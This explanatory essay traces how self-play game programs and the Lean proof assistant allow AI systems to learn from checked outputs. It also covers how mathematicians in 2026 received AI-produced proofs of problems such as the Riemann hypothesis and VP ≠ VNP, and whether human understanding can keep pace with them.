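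The program's successor, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The 2017 preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play* reports 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, points out that only the design is general. A network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

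Self-play avoids the losses of a closed loop because the rules determine the result of every game. They also determine the true value of every position, so with enough computation a program could in principle work out everything there is to know about the game. Most knowledge, such as the height of Mount Everest, can't be learned this way, however many games a program plays.

A program can still play badly in positions that its own games rarely reach. AlphaGo Zero's developers added random noise to the search so that the program would keep trying unlikely moves. This doesn't always suffice. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and co-workers (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly from self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into losing a large circular group of stones, a mistake that human players can learn to exploit.

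### Proofs as a game with an exact referee

Mathematicians have a comparable check in proof assistants, which are programs that verify proofs written as code. The most widely used is Lean, introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how it spares researchers much repeated checking by hand. A small part of Lean called the kernel tests every step against basic logical axioms. Because the kernel could have a bug, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

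Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, compares proving a theorem in it to playing a computer game. The user sees a goal and the available assumptions, then makes moves called tactics until no goals are left. One of his examples is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. The assumption is that n = 2k + 1 for some k, and the goal is to write n² in the same form. Multiplying out gives n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which completes the goal.

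A developer can build a training loop on this. The model tries to prove many formal statements, Lean checks the attempts, and training makes the moves in the accepted proofs more likely. The improved model can then prove harder statements, and those proofs become the next training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) learned this way, by trying to prove or disprove statements that another model had translated from ordinary mathematical language. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. According to the timeline on Lean's website, in May 2026 a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

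Even a bad translation can produce valid training data for such a loop. If the translator changes a problem's meaning, the model proves a different statement from the one intended, but the proof is still correct. The checker is therefore much stronger than the fallible verifiers in the theory of collapse, whose mistakes can build up over generations.

Proofs are harder to learn from than games in one respect. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the player, and every game has a result, but a failed proof attempt may give no useful signal. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a statement per attempt, 100 attempts will produce at least one proof about 63% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, 100 attempts will almost certainly produce none. Developers therefore need a supply of statements hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough for it to prove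 sometimes.

### Correct, checkable and understood

These loops separate three properties that people often treat as one. A result is correct if it is true. It is checkable by machine if a program can confirm it in a reasonable time. People understand it if they can explain why it holds and use the idea elsewhere.

AlphaZero's move in a complicated chess position may be the best one available, but no computer can confirm this because there are too many continuations to check. Applying the rules can confirm only that the program went on to win.

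The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be checked, but nobody fully understood it when it appeared. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Specialists confirmed it the next day, although Alpöge had written that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

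By contrast, experts quickly understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which rules out one kind of large advantage for quantum computers. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced the proof in November 2026 and said it had used an internal Claude model. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) said he had not yet understood the proof himself, but trusted it because Lean had accepted it and other experts had worked through the argument. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition of it.

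People still have to check that the formal statement is the problem they care about, because Lean confirms only that the code proves that statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The same step caused trouble with OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI said it had proved that the theory exists, which is part of a Millennium Prize problem. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the released code proves a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description doesn't accept without proof of further properties. If Woit is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the code has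 no errors.

### What people have learned from superhuman players

People can learn to understand some superhuman play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. *PNAS* published the study in 2025.

They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activations that distinguished the line of play it preferred from a worse one it had considered. They kept concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new positions of the same kind.

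All four did better on the new positions. If each was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve by chance in about one of every 16 such studies. Some of the gain could also have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The result is therefore good evidence that experts can learn something from the examples, but weak evidence about how much. The test measured whether they found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they later won more games or could put the concepts into words.

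For *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and co-workers used a superhuman Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The program estimated the chance of winning after each human move and compared it with the chance after its own choice. Players made significantly better decisions after AlphaGo arrived. They also made more moves that nobody had recorded in the same situation before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

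This comparison over time had no control group, so other changes in training may have contributed. A player can also score well by memorising the openings a program plays most often without understanding them. Still, the increase in new moves counts against the fear that people who learn from one superior system must all settle on a few standard answers. Unlike readers of AI-written web pages, Go players could also try an idea in a game and see whether it worked.

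### How mathematicians received the proofs of autumn 2026

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of three hours of computing by the standards of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service.

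Many of the proofs came with Lean code that a computer could check, but people had to check the rest. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without Lean code could contain mistakes, and promised to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public.

Many mathematicians found the papers almost impossible to read, and having the Lean code did not always help. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who studied the paper to understand the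 verified result could have spent weeks on the wrong argument, which is much the same risk as with unfaithful reasoning.

Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP followed on November 23, and OpenAI's came about six hours later. The problem dates from 1979 and concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants efficiently even for huge tables. The proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications is comparably efficient for permanents.

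OpenAI and Anthropic both released Lean code, and Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic acknowledged no human mathematician had yet checked its work. The same article quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge calling the progress unprecedented, but adds that researchers need time to study the proofs and work out where else their methods apply.

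Mathematicians disagreed most sharply over the Riemann proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing the discovery to finding the right volume in a library that holds every possible book. He thought work on the hypothesis could now begin. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* also quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who says almost nobody doubted the hypothesis, so mathematicians had mainly wanted to know why it was true.

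### Whether understanding can keep up

The best case for optimism is the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in the October release. The conjecture says, roughly, that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, finding one that satisfies even 1% can be extremely hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem since about 2009, studied the proof with several leading experts and the help of GPT-6 Astra.

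By early November, Moshkovitz could explain in a public lecture why earlier attempts had failed and how the AI's new construction got around the obstacle. Moshkovitz also identified some smaller ideas in the proof that could be useful elsewhere. The three-hour lecture did not reach the last main part of the argument. Aaronson, who is married to Moshkovitz, writes that experts are preparing more readable versions.

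The Riemann proof has also become more manageable. Alpöge conceded that the code was full of unnecessary material, and others soon cut it from 17 million lines to 300,000, or 76,000 with extreme compression. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that leading mathematicians are starting to understand the proof. Its argument extends a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem, which gives them a familiar place to start. In the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge expected the proof to become far simpler.

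Another project gives a rough idea of how long the shortened proof might be on paper. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math had AI agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page. At that rate, the shortened proof's 300,000 lines would fill around 140 pages, which is long but not unusual for a major proof. The ratio varies widely between projects, and a short proof can still be hard to understand.

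The main reason for pessimism is the number of papers. In a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler calls most of the October papers extremely difficult to read and apparently useless. There are too few experts to verify and summarise them all, and Strassler fears that tens of thousands more could eventually arrive every month.

Suppose one expert group needed four weeks to understand each of the 372 families, about as long as the work on Unique Games had taken by the first lectures. A single group would need almost 29 years to understand them all, and 100 groups would need between three and four months. These may be overestimates, since most of the results are probably easier. Mathematicians could catch up with one such release, but not with a new one every month.

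AI can also help explain proofs. An anonymous early-career researcher, also on Planet Musings, says GPT already explains proofs very well step by step, and doubts that mathematicians can justify their jobs by explaining results better. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. But Lean does not check explanations in ordinary language, and the Navier–Stokes case shows that a paper can differ from the verified proof. A person therefore has to understand enough of both to notice a mismatch. At Axiom, by contrast, the AI system produces the formal proof and human mathematicians then write the explanation, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

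Mathematicians can use a checked theorem before they understand its proof. Many earlier results assumed the Riemann hypothesis and now hold without that assumption. The ideas in the proof are harder to reuse, because someone must first identify them. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. People had tried these ideas but had not managed to combine them. That should make the earlier proof easier to learn from than one built on unfamiliar methods.

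Both views can therefore be right about different results. Experts will study a result on a famous conjecture, as they did for Unique Games, while hundreds of correct minor results may remain unread. The problem is worse outside mathematics, where a medical or materials model may produce an answer that nobody can explain and no equivalent of Lean exists to certify it.

### Which systems learned from AI outputs

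AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from their own games, and AlphaProof from its own checked proofs. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how people used the models behind the proofs of autumn 2026, but not how much of the models' training consisted of AI-written proofs. Reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts probably contributed, since it is now a standard part of training. The 2026 proofs are therefore strong evidence about what machine checking can do, but not a direct test of training on AI outputs.

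Future models may provide a clearer test, because AI has now written much of the available Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that the original Riemann proof alone is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. If so, that proof and the Stacks translation would together make up at least two-thirds of a collection containing both of them and all the human code.

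Training on such a collection should not teach a model false theorems, because Lean has checked them. But Lean does not check whether code is clear or concise, just as a reward for correct answers does not measure whether the reasoning is readable. A model trained on the original Riemann files could learn to write similarly cluttered proofs. The 300,000-line version proves the same theorem with less than 2% of the code, so developers who want readable proofs have good reason to use it instead.
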